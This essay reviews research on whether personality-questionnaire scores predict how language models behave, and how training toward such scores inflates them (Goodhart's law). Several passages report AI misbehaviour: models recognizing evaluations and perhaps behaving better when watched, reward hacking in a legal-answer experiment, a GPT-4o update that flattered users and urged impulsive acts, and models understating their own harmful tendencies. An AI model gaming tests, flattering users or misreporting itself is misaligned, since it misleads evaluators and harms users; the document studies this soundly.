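The five editors first met in 2004 for a panel discussion of faking, but they soon turned to whether the tests were valid at all. Neal Schmitt, one of the editors, said that faking matters only if the test is valid. Campion reviewed 12 meta-analyses of personality tests and found a median correlation of .10 with job performance, or .18 after statistical corrections. The corresponding figures for tests of cognitive ability were .20 and .40. Most of the editors concluded that employers should reconsider using published self-report questionnaires to select staff.

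The article by Morgeson and colleagues drew two replies. Deniz Ones and colleagues argued that faking does not harm predictive validity and that the Big Five predict performance better in combination. Tett and Christiansen took faking more seriously, but thought employers could predict performance better by choosing narrower traits that suit the job. In their rejoinder, Morgeson and colleagues pointed out that Ones's own corrected estimate for overall performance was .23, whether one used all five traits or conscientiousness alone. They called Tett and Christiansen's ideas intriguing but saw little data to support them yet.

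The editors' most useful evidence concerns how researchers measure the outcome a test is meant to predict. Integrity tests, which employers use to screen out dishonest applicants, had an average validity of .37 in a large meta-analysis. Schmitt thought this figure was very inflated because many of the tests ask people to admit to theft or dishonesty, and many of the studies then checked the scores against further admissions. In seven studies that tested applicants and later measured theft without relying on admissions, the average was only .09. Murphy thought the true validity was somewhat higher than Schmitt did, but agreed that nobody knew quite what these tests measured. Similarly, in a 1995 review that the rejoinder cites, conscientiousness correlated .449 with employees' reports of their own altruism but only .043 with independent ratings.

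The low correlations give reason for caution. Faking can't lower a validity of .10 by much, and a high validity may result from people describing themselves the same way twice. Hollenbeck noted, however, that small gains in accuracy add up when an organization makes many decisions, even if they barely improve the odds of getting any one decision right.

### Applicants compared with language models

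An applicant who fakes a personality test goes to work with the same personality as before, but training a language model to score higher can change the model itself. If a developer trains a model to give more conscientious answers, that same model will later do the work, and it may do it more carefully. Its higher score could therefore reflect a real improvement.

This also makes inflation harder to measure. Psychologists can retest the same person when no job is at stake, but developers have no equivalent way to get an uninflated score from a trained model. They can test a version saved before training, but that version may have had different dispositions, so the difference between the two scores could be inflation, real change or both.

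A model's score can be inflated without any intent to deceive. The closest human parallel is a job applicant who picks whatever answer the employer seems to want.

Another difference is that employers and researchers can study thousands of applicants, but there are only dozens of commercial language models. In a pool of 100 applicants, five fakers barely changed the correlation, while in a group of six, one faker eliminated it. The market for language models is closer in size to the small group, so one developer's training could greatly change how well scores predict conduct across models. That change would also be hard to detect. By the editors' calculation, a researcher needs 193 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .20. With 30 models, a correlation must reach about .36 to be statistically significant.

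Customers also tend to choose one or two models from the top of a ranking, and faking harms employers most when they select applicants this way. If some developers train toward the score more than others, customers could end up choosing the model trained most on the questionnaire.

The argument that faking can be a useful skill is much stronger for a salesperson than for a model under a safety evaluation. Telling customers what they want to hear may help close a sale, but a model that gives evaluators the answers they want, whether or not those answers are true, is showing a form of the flattery or deception they hope to detect.

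## How optimization separates a trait score from conduct

In the hiring example with six applicants, five extra points for everyone left the correlation between score and job rating at .65, while exaggeration by one applicant cut it to zero. What mattered was how the extra points spread across the applicants. The same is true of language models, and a short equation is enough to calculate the damage. A model's trait score, X, has four parts:

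X = T + G + B + e

T is the trait, the model's actual disposition. G is inflation, the points that optimization adds without changing the disposition. B is response bias, and e is noise that varies between runs of the questionnaire. Y is the model's conduct, which an evaluator measures separately and scores so that higher is better.

Suppose that T has a variance of 1 across models, and that B and e each have a variance of .25. The three are unrelated to one another. Conduct correlates .50 with T and has nothing to do with the other parts of the score. Before anyone optimizes, G is zero for every model, so the variance of X is 1 + .25 + .25 = 1.5. The correlation between score and conduct is then

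r(X,Y) = .50 × 1/√1.5 = .41.

Bias and noise have already reduced the score's predictive power by almost a fifth, to .41. This is still a generous starting point, since it is about the upper limit for broad traits in people.

### Four kinds of inflation

The table shows how different kinds of inflation change this result. The last column gives the expected trait level, relative to the average model, of a model that scores two standard deviations above the mean, such as one a customer might pick from a ranking. These values hold if every part of the score follows a bell curve.

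| What optimization adds | Variance of X | r between score and conduct | Expected trait of a top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | .41 | 1.63 |
| The same inflation for every model | 1.5 | .41 | 1.63 |
| Uneven inflation, unrelated to the trait | 3.5 | .27 | 1.07 |
| Half of each model's shortfall | .75 | .29 | 1.15 |
| All of each model's shortfall | .5 | 0 | 0 |

If optimization raises every model's score by the same amount, the models' ranking stays the same, as it did for the job applicants. The inflation misleads only someone who reads a single score as an absolute level.

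Uneven inflation, as when only some developers train toward the score, does more harm. If G has a variance of 2 and is unrelated to the trait, the variance of X grows to 3.5 and the correlation falls to .50/√3.5 = .27. Most of the variance in scores then comes from differences in how developers trained their models for the test.

Inflation can also depend on the trait. A developer may have a certain level in mind and train until the model's score gets there, so that the weakest models gain the most. Suppose that this level is 2 and that training makes up half of each model's shortfall. A model with a trait of −1 is 3 points short and gains 1.5, while a model with a trait of 1 gains only .5. In general G = 1 − 0.5T. The 1 is the same for everyone and does not affect the correlation, which leaves G = −0.5T. The score then contains only half of the trait along with all of the bias and noise:

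r(X,Y) = .50 × .5/√.75 = .29.

If training makes up the whole shortfall, then G equals a constant minus T, and the trait cancels out of the equation. The models still get slightly different scores, but these differences consist entirely of response bias and noise, so a ranking based on them has no relation to conduct.

### When training raises the trait itself

In all of these cases, optimization leaves the disposition unchanged, but training can also change it. If the uneven gains with a variance of 2 are real gains in T, and conduct follows the trait as before, the variance of X is again 3.5. But the correlation with conduct rises from .41 to .65, because models now differ more in a trait that affects what they do. An evaluator who saw only the scores could not tell this case from the one in which the correlation fell to .27.

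An evaluator can also mistake real improvement for inflation. If training closes half of each model's shortfall in the trait, average conduct improves by half a standard deviation, but the correlation drops to .16, lower than when the same gain in score was pure inflation. The correlation drops because the models have become more alike in the trait (range restriction), so other influences on conduct account for more of the remaining differences. A falling correlation does not prove inflation, so the evaluator also has to check whether average conduct improved.

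### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure can weaken its relationship with a goal, which it calls regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The paper notes that these often occur together.

The regressional variant needs no training, because picking models with high scores also tends to pick those with favorable bias and noise. In the worked example, the standard deviation of X is √1.5, or 1.22, so a model two standard deviations above the mean scores 2.45 points above it, about what the best of 27 models would score on average. But only two-thirds of the variance in X comes from the trait, so the expected trait is 2.45/1.5 = 1.63. Response bias and noise account for about .41 each.

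*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, describes this as the easiest variant to deal with, since a statistician can correct for it. Here, that means multiplying every model's advantage by two-thirds. This lowers the estimates without changing their order, so the top scorer still has the highest expected trait level. The correction is much larger when a developer chooses among versions of one model that hardly differ in the trait. If the trait's variance among them were .10 and the variances of bias and noise stayed at .25 each, only a sixth of the winner's advantage would be real.

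In the extremal variant, optimization pushes models into a range where the old relationship between trait and conduct no longer holds. Among ordinary assistants, a higher agreeableness score might go with more considerate behavior. A model trained to the top of the scale might also agree with users who are wrong or about to hurt themselves. The worked cases leave this out because they keep the link between trait and conduct fixed at .50. In the extremal case that link weakens or reverses, although the score may still measure agreeableness accurately. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, this can happen because a curved relationship looks straight over the observed range, or because the process itself changes beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem to extrapolation and describes it as harder to anticipate than the regressional variant, because the behavior changes sharply.

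The causal variant occurs when a developer changes something that correlates with good conduct but does not cause it. In its simplest form, metric manipulation, the developer sets the score directly, like a teacher who alters grades. Training a model on the best answers to ten honesty items comes close to this. The developer can also intervene partway between the trait and the score. A questionnaire works only if a respondent's disposition shapes its self-description, which then determines the score. If training sets the self-description regardless of the disposition, the disposition no longer affects the score, and the correlation falls to zero.

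A third form involves a shared cause. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who improves students' scores on two tests by training general test-taking skills. The two scores will then probably correlate less, because the students differ less in skills that affect both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but rewarding length makes answers longer without making them better. Similarly, if honest models use more hedged and careful wording, a developer who rewards that wording may raise a model's honesty score without making the model more honest.

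In the adversarial variant, another party with different goals works against the measure. That party could be a developer. If a regulator approves only models with high honesty scores, developers have an incentive to raise the score in whatever way is easiest. It could also be the model itself, if it can tell that it is being tested and has a reason to look good. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment evaluation in 14 percent of samples and reasoned about how the environment would grade it in 48 percent. Apollo could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in its tests than in real use, but these results do not show that the model gamed the tests. Covert actions were less common where the model voiced awareness of being tested, though differences between the test environments explained that pattern.

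### When more optimization becomes harmful

With regressional error alone, the top scorer has less of the trait than its score suggests, but still more than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines when stricter selection stops helping and when it does harm. The paper treats a measure as the sum of a goal and a discrepancy. Here, the goal is the trait and the discrepancy is everything else in the score. The effect of stricter selection depends mainly on the tail of the discrepancy, which is how quickly large errors become rare.

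If the trait and the error both follow normal distributions, very large errors are so rare that a high score remains good evidence of a high trait. The correlation between score and trait among top scorers falls toward zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. In the worked example, the correlation is .82 across all models and about .40 within the top 1 percent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this outcome benign because stricter selection keeps raising the average trait of the selected models, even though the score gets worse at ranking them.

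El-Mhamdi and Hoang also considered a goal limited to values between 0 and 1, with errors that follow an exponential distribution, which has a thicker tail than a normal distribution. Stricter selection improves the goal at first, but beyond some point it has no further effect, and the correlation between the measure and the goal among the selected models is exactly zero. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless.

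Selection becomes harmful when the errors follow a power law, which makes extreme values much more common. In one such distribution, the errors above any given size average 1.5 times that size. Suppose that the trait runs from 0 to 1 and a developer keeps only models that score above 10. A model with a trait of 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass. Models like this that pass have an average error of 13.5 and an average score of 14.5. A model with a trait of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and those that pass have an average error and score of 15. Among the models that pass, a higher score now indicates a lower trait on average. As selection gets stricter, the average trait of the chosen models first rises, then falls sharply to what it would be if the developer had chosen at random.

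With such errors, strict selection is safe only if the measure is extremely accurate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that a measure that correlates .9 with the goal should not be used to select a group smaller than the top 49 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of .99995, far higher than any trait questionnaire achieves.

These results assume that errors are unrelated to the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the worst models also have the thickest-tailed errors, optimization can make the expected value of the goal worse without limit. This pattern is plausible for honesty, because a model that deceives readily may be especially good at producing a perfect honesty score.

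To test whether real errors have thick tails, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined rewards from two open reward models, which are networks that score text roughly as a human rater would. The models scored 30,000 random token strings and 16,000 language model outputs. The results were mostly consistent with thin tails, although one test on random strings was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, but Kwa and colleagues caution that errors are probably not independent of quality in practice, and that future rewards could have thicker tails.

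They also point out that a reward with an upper limit prevents the kind of failure they studied, in which reward grows without bound while usefulness stays at its original level. A questionnaire scale that stops at 50 points has such a limit, but training can still bring every model to 50 points regardless of its disposition. For trait questionnaires, this seems a more realistic danger than an astronomically large error.

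### A measured case: legal style without legal answers

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) studied a case where both the optimized score and the goal could be measured throughout training. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The training reward depended on an answer's length and how many legal citations and how much legal jargon it contained, but not on whether it was correct. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made those with above-average reward more likely. Sahoo and Shenk also recorded a "true reward" that was not used in training, which was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

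Over about 15,000 scored answers, the training reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero even though the model's behavior changed greatly. Before training, the model answered in the required format 90 percent of the time, and its correct and wrong answers roughly cancelled out in the true reward. Afterward it used the format only 10.9 percent of the time, so few answers of either kind counted. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50 percent, which is chance level, to 7.2 percent. Much of the decline came early. On a smaller test set, accuracy fell from 50 percent to 33 percent between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run.

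The model had not clearly become worse at law. When it did answer, it was right 65.7 percent of the time, up from 55.6 percent, although only about 35 answers remained. The model had to put its answer at the end, and its responses grew until they filled the 256-token limit, so Sahoo and Shenk can't say whether it learned to avoid committing to an answer or just ran out of space.

The experiment is good evidence that a score can rise a lot without any gain in what it is supposed to represent. It is much weaker evidence that optimization destroys validity, because the score had little validity in the first place. The training reward and the true reward were nearly uncorrelated for most of the run, and the model was guessing at the start. Sahoo and Shenk also trained only one model, in a single run.

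Sahoo and Shenk had designed a separate score to detect answers that merely looked lawyerly. This score rose from .84 to .98 and clustered near its maximum, because it depended mostly on length, which the training reward also encouraged. A similar check on an inflated trait score would be of little use if training inflated it too.

Traits have surface features too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists wordiness, excessive politeness and sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily) as features that models exaggerate to get a better reward. A grader that scores agreeableness partly by polite wording would also encourage exaggerated politeness.

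### How a trait score becomes a target

The most direct way to optimize for a trait score is to use it as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company did this for sycophancy, scoring the model's responses in conversations that resembled real use. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o model to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users.

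This could well be the benign case, since sycophancy fell in real conversations as well as on the test. But if similar graders scored both, a habit that such graders mistakenly rate as less sycophantic would improve both figures.

Anthropic has also described training its model Claude on traits directly, in an account quoted on a programmer's blog (Willison, 2024). Claude wrote messages relevant to a trait, produced several responses to each, and ranked the responses by how well they fit the character it had been given. Anthropic then trained a preference model on these rankings to reward responses that fit. Both companies' accounts describe training on judgments of the model's responses, and neither describes rewarding answers to a personality questionnaire. Training on responses leaves more room for a real change in disposition than training on questionnaire answers, although experiments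 that test this have had mixed results.

A developer can also train several versions of a model without regard to the trait and release the one with the best score. This does not inflate any single version's score, but it introduces the regressional error, since the winner's score is partly luck. Selection is a weaker form of optimization than training. The best of 27 models scores about two standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 only about 3.2. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that picking the best of several answers from one model avoids the severe failures that can occur in training, even with fairly thick-tailed rewards, because the reward rises slowly with the number of answers. The proof does not cover choosing among whole models, but there too the developer can only pick from what already exists.

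Public evidence that developers select models for their traits is partial. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests each candidate model's personality, among other things, and then tries promising candidates on a small number of users. The company also promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release. That makes the evaluations a minimum standard, which is a milder form of selection than releasing whichever version scores highest. Anthropic assesses character traits in an automated audit of its models' behavior, but this doesn't show that it chooses versions by those traits.

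The third route is training on approval, which can raise a trait score even if no one is tracking the score. The same OpenAI post describes an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the problem because it can favor agreeable responses. The updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

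OpenAI documented a change in conduct but did not report an agreeableness score. If the score had risen too, it might have described the model's agreeable manner quite accurately while giving a false impression of its safety, as in the extremal variant. OpenAI's review process had no specific test for sycophancy at the time. Its other behavioral tests and the trial with users generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

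## How well trait scores predict what language models do

The worked example starts with a correlation of .41 between trait scores and conduct, which is high enough for optimization to lower it substantially. Researchers have measured correlations in language models ranging from .67 to roughly zero. The high ones come from experiments in which a prompt tells the model what personality to adopt, while most of the low ones come from models that describe themselves without such instructions.

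### When a prompt sets the personality

Serapio-García and colleagues built prompts to set any Big Five trait to one of nine levels, using 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", and qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". Four large models, including GPT-4o, completed a 300-item questionnaire and wrote social media posts under each of 2,250 prompts. Separate software then rated the personality expressed in the posts. Questionnaire scores and these ratings correlated .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people.

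Posts are a better criterion than a second questionnaire, but here the prompt shaped both the posts and the scores. The prompted trait level correlated .80 or more, on average, with the questionnaire scores of 11 of the 12 models tested this way, and .68 to .82 with the ratings of the posts. If scores and posts had only the prompt in common, their correlation would be about the product of these two correlations. Using .75, the midpoint of the second range, that gives .80 × .75 = .60, or .68 if the first correlation were .90. The prompt alone can therefore account for most of the observed .67 correlation between scores and posts, perhaps all of it. A model prompted to be extremely anxious gives anxious answers and writes anxious posts. This shows that the model follows the instruction consistently, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to know how the model behaves without one.

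Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, used the same kind of prompt in safety tests. One prompt told the model to respond as someone "extremely messy, extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy" and so on, which lowered its conscientiousness score to near the bottom of the scale. They then tested the models on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common false beliefs), ETHICS (moral judgments), WMDP (hazardous knowledge, for example about biological weapons), MMLU (general knowledge), and a sycophancy test in which the user rejects the model's answer.

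The low-conscientiousness prompt lowered the safety test scores of GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick by 20 to 40 percentage points and substantially lowered their general knowledge scores. A prompt that combined low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism lowered accuracy on everyday moral judgments by 26.4 points in GPT-4.1 and 22.0 in Llama 3 70B, but lowered MMLU scores by less than 3. High extraversion lowered TruthfulQA scores by 4.6 to 9.4 points.

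These large effects show that a persona can matter for safety. They are weaker evidence about how models behave, because most of the tests are multiple choice. A model playing a careless character may pick a wrong answer because the character would. Lower scores on WMDP aren't obviously bad for safety, since they indicate less knowledge of hazardous material. Fitz and colleagues also used only one wording for each personality, and they warn that small changes to a prompt can greatly affect the results.

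### Trait scores and behavioral tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether trait scores predict behavior when nobody assigns a personality. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

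- **Risk-taking:** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
- **Social bias:** The model matches names from different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- **Honesty:** The model answers factual questions, some of them about invented things, and states its confidence twice. An honest model's confidence should match its accuracy and stay the same on review.
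- **Sycophancy:** The model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion in front. Switching sides counts as sycophancy.

Each model did this under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and repetition. Han and colleagues then checked whether its trait scores were related to its behavior in the direction that research on people would predict. About 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those were in the predicted direction, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

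Only about 5 percent of links would be significant by chance, so the questionnaires were not completely unrelated to behavior. But an evaluator who knew that a model's agreeableness score had risen could not have predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. The links varied with the trait, the task and the model, whereas a link that runs opposite to the human one could still be useful if it were consistent across models. The largest models did somewhat better, with 64 percent of links in the human direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3-235B, though only Qwen3-235B's share was clearly above chance.

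In a second experiment, Han and colleagues gave models an agreeable persona and used logistic regression to test whether the persona could be detected from questionnaire scores or from behavior. The coefficient for the agreeableness score was 3.95, so each additional standard deviation on the questionnaire multiplied by about 52 the odds that the model had been given the persona. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by 1.03 and could easily be due to chance. Other wordings of the persona gave sycophancy coefficients between −0.05 and 0.32, so some wordings may have a small effect. A persona meant to raise self-regulation similarly changed the questionnaire answers but not how models played the card game.

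This seems to conflict with the large effects Fitz and colleagues found. Their prompts were more extreme, and their biggest effects came from lowering desirable traits, whereas Han's personas raised them. Either difference could explain the discrepancy, but neither experiment is enough to tell.

### Asking about the task itself

Broad traits predict single behaviors weakly in people too, so the Big Five may have been the wrong instrument. Kocielnik and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, used similar tasks with 11 models to compare the Big Five with questions about the specific task, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully. In the most favorable condition, the model answered the questions and did the task in one conversation, so it could still see its answers as it acted.

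In that condition, the task-specific questions predicted behavior about as well as people's intentions predict what they do. The correlation averaged .40 across the three tasks where behavior is mostly deliberate (honesty, sycophancy and the card game). The best Big Five trait for each of these tasks correlated with behavior at only .06 or .07. Of the 88 Big Five correlations across all four tasks, three were significant and one of those was in the expected direction, which is no better than chance.

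Kocielnik and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the questions and the task in separate conversations. The table shows results for questions about the model's attitude (honesty) or intention (the other tasks). The last column shows whether the same settings led to the same behavior in both versions of the experiment.

| Task | r, same conversation | r, separate conversations | Consistency of behavior |
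|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The correlation for sycophancy vanished once the questionnaire was out of the models' view. Their self-reports had stayed fairly consistent between the two versions (.59), but their behavior had not. The questions presented a policy for the model to evaluate, and models tended to adopt whatever policy they had just evaluated, so the questionnaire influenced the behavior it was supposed to predict.

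In practice, an evaluator gives a model the questionnaire in one conversation and people use the model in others. When the test separated the conversations in this way, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, still showed a reliably positive correlation between self-reports and behavior, averaging about .65 across tasks. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from .72 to −.14. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-reports more consistent from one conversation to the next, but it didn't restore the correlation with behavior in any of the other nine.

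In the implicit bias result, models gave more stereotyped answers in the settings where they most strongly said they intended to avoid bias. This relationship is stable, so an evaluator could in principle use it, but anyone who took those statements at face value would underestimate bias in the settings where it was greatest.

Honesty scores predict behavior best here, with a correlation of .53 across separate conversations. But the task measures whether a model handles its own confidence sensibly, not whether it would deceive someone to reach a goal. The correlation is also within-model.

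### Comparing finished models

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, directly tested whether trait scores predict how models differ in behavior. The study used 300 items describing assistant behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, in case human traits were the wrong ones to measure. Each of the 25 models, which came from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times. Answers to the rating-scale items grouped into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

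The behavior to be predicted was each model's responses to 20 everyday prompts, with five responses per prompt. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of the responses on the same five traits as the questionnaire, and three language models rated all the responses. The questionnaire's internal consistency was excellent by the usual standards, with Cronbach's alpha of at least .93 for every trait. Yet its scores correlated only .09 on average with the human ratings, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −.07 to .18.

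Noisy ratings explain only a small part of the weak correlations between models' questionnaire scores and people's ratings. Raters disagreed enough that even a perfect questionnaire could have correlated only .55 to .78 with their ratings, but after correction for unreliable measurement, four of the five correlations still lay between −.18 and .26. The guardedness result is the most relevant to safety. Raters agreed more about which models were guarded than about any other trait, but the models' own guardedness scores correlated −.14 with the raters' scores. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's questionnaire score was slightly below average for guardedness, while people rated it far above average.

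Verbosity scored highest, at .40, but the confidence interval, based on only 25 models, included zero. Self-reported verbosity was also only weakly related to how many words a model wrote (.12).

How well responsiveness scores predicted behavior depended heavily on who rated it. The scores correlated .53 with ratings from language models but .18 with ratings from people, even though both groups rated the same models and broadly agreed with each other. Integrity tests in hiring had a similar problem. A developer who validated a questionnaire with automated graders alone could conclude that it worked even if it predicted people's ratings poorly.

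Contreras also wrote items that describe a scenario and offer four possible responses. The models' rankings on these items were unrelated to their rankings on direct statements about the same tendencies (average r = −.07). If two formats of one questionnaire produce such different rankings, they can't both be measuring a stable disposition.

### What separates one model's score from another's

One explanation for these weak correlations is that models' trait scores differ mostly for reasons other than their traits. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found an early sign of this using the 50-item IPIP questionnaire. People who agree that they are extraverted usually disagree that they are introverted, but models often agreed with both. Sühr and colleagues scored each trait once from its positively keyed items and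 once from its reverse-keyed items, then took the difference. The average difference was close to zero in a sample of about a million people, but it was 0.6 points on the five-point scale for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, worked out how much of the variation between models comes from this kind of response bias. They gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Their method starts from a simple model of how a respondent answers one item on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is the midpoint:

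answer = 3 + k(T − 3) + B + e

As before, T is the trait, B is response bias and e is noise. The key, k, is +1 for a forward-keyed (positively keyed) item such as "I worry about things" on the neuroticism scale, and −1 for a reverse-keyed one such as "I keep my cool". Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, which leaves

forward average = T + B

reverse average = 6 − T + B.

A trait moves a model's average scores on the forward and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, while agreement bias moves both the same way. Suppose one model averages 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse-keyed ones. Half the difference is 1, so its trait score is one point above the midpoint of 3, at 4, and its bias is zero. A second model that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3 and a bias of +1, because it tends to agree with both kinds of item.

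Now compare many respondents. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages will have low reverse averages, and the correlation between the two (ρ) will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it will be positive. As long as T and B are unrelated, the covariance of the two averages is var(B) − var(T), and each average has a variance of var(T) + var(B). Therefore

ρ = [var(B) − var(T)] / [var(B) + var(T)],

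and adding 1 and dividing by 2 gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

(1 + ρ)/2 = var(B) / [var(T) + var(B)].

For neuroticism, ρ was −.82 among people and +.68 among models. Bias thus accounted for 9 percent of the differences between people and 84 percent of the differences between models. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people and 81 to 90 percent of those between models.

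The finding held up in several checks. Without the five models that gave every item the same number, correlations were still .55 to .74. Items containing "not" did not explain the result. Larger open models were hardly less biased than smaller ones. The ten proprietary models were less biased, and their bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness was about as large as the typical person's. Ten models are too few for a separate estimate, but the problem is probably milder among the commercial assistants that most people use.

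In the worked example, bias had a variance of .25 and the trait a variance of 1, so bias made up 20 percent of the two combined, not far above the human figures. Raising that share to 85 percent takes a bias variance of 5.67. If every item is forward-keyed, the correlation between score and conduct then falls from .41 to .50/√(1 + 5.67 + .25) = .19, even without any optimization.

A scale with equal numbers of forward and reverse-keyed items, like IPIP's for extraversion, avoids this. That helps only if the models differ in the trait, and the models Meyer and colleagues tested clustered near its midpoint. Bias can account for a large share of the differences between models' scores without being large itself, if the models barely differ in anything else.

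Response bias also makes questionnaires look more reliable than they are. Meyer and colleagues extended the analysis to 29 scales and tasks, most of them about risk-taking. Models' answers seemed very consistent on scales where nearly all the items were keyed the same way (alphas from .85 to .96), but consistency fell to about zero where the keying was balanced. The proportion of reverse-keyed items predicted a scale's apparent reliability almost perfectly in models (r = −.95) but much less well in people (r = −.41).

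Tasks that record choices were no better than questionnaires. Some models, for example, favored the option labeled "B" whether it was the safe bet or the risky one. So a trait test built from scenarios also has to vary where the good answer appears. Otherwise, a developer could pick a test whose layout suits the model's bias and improve the model's profile without any training.

### Whether a model's self-description is about itself

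A model could have stable dispositions and still be unable to report them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this by asking models to predict their own behavior on nine evaluations, including ones for sycophancy, lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and breaking rules as an agent. They tested 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each evaluation had many conditions. In the sycophancy test, each condition was an academic subject, and the behavior was how often the model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back. The table shows how well different predictions matched a model's actual rates across conditions.

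| Source of the prediction | Average r |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | .04 |
| The model, shown its measured behavior in other conditions | .19 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | .24 |
| The model, shown the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | .28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact questions | .35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | .53 |

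More information improved the predictions, but the model did just as well when asked about "capable AI agents in general" as when asked about itself. Other models' descriptions of themselves fit it better than its own did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general picture of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them, but no special knowledge of their own tendencies. The most capable models were not detectably better at predicting their own behavior than the smaller ones.

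Models gave more flattering answers when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves. On a test of ability, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Self-reports can therefore be inflated before any developer trains toward them. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, but their advance prediction that models would understate harmful behavior also held up.

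Some of these tests left little for a model to know about itself. If all models find the same subjects hard, then a general picture of AI is all anyone needs. To allow for this, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of a model's reliable variation was its own:

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. If r were .60 and c were .90, the share would be .56. The actual estimates ranged from about .04 for ability and .10 for cheating on tasks to about .97 for following a company's policies as an agent. In the last case, self-reports had a lot of model-specific behavior to predict, yet on the two evaluations of this kind they correlated only .01 and .08 with behavior.

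These correlations concern which situations bring out a behavior in one model, so they don't establish whether a model that predicts low rates of that behavior for itself overall is safer than one that predicts high rates. The tests are also public, and a model that recognized one might behave better than usual on it.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behavior. The models got better at predicting the kind of behavior they had trained on, but the training also changed that behavior, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before the training.

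### How much validity there is to lose

Self-report scores for broad traits probably predict very little of what a language model does, much as Neal Schmitt argued about personality tests in hiring. If agreeableness scores correlate .06 with a model's behavior, a developer who trains toward a higher score destroys almost no information. The harm is that a buyer who sees the score rise from 35 to 48 will tend to assume that something about the model's behavior improved, when even the original 35 predicted almost nothing about it.

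This conclusion could change, because trait scores may predict behavior in some models. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Qwen3-235B each did much better than most models in one experiment or another, and no one has tested many models. But Qwen's good result disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations, and newer models were no better at describing themselves.

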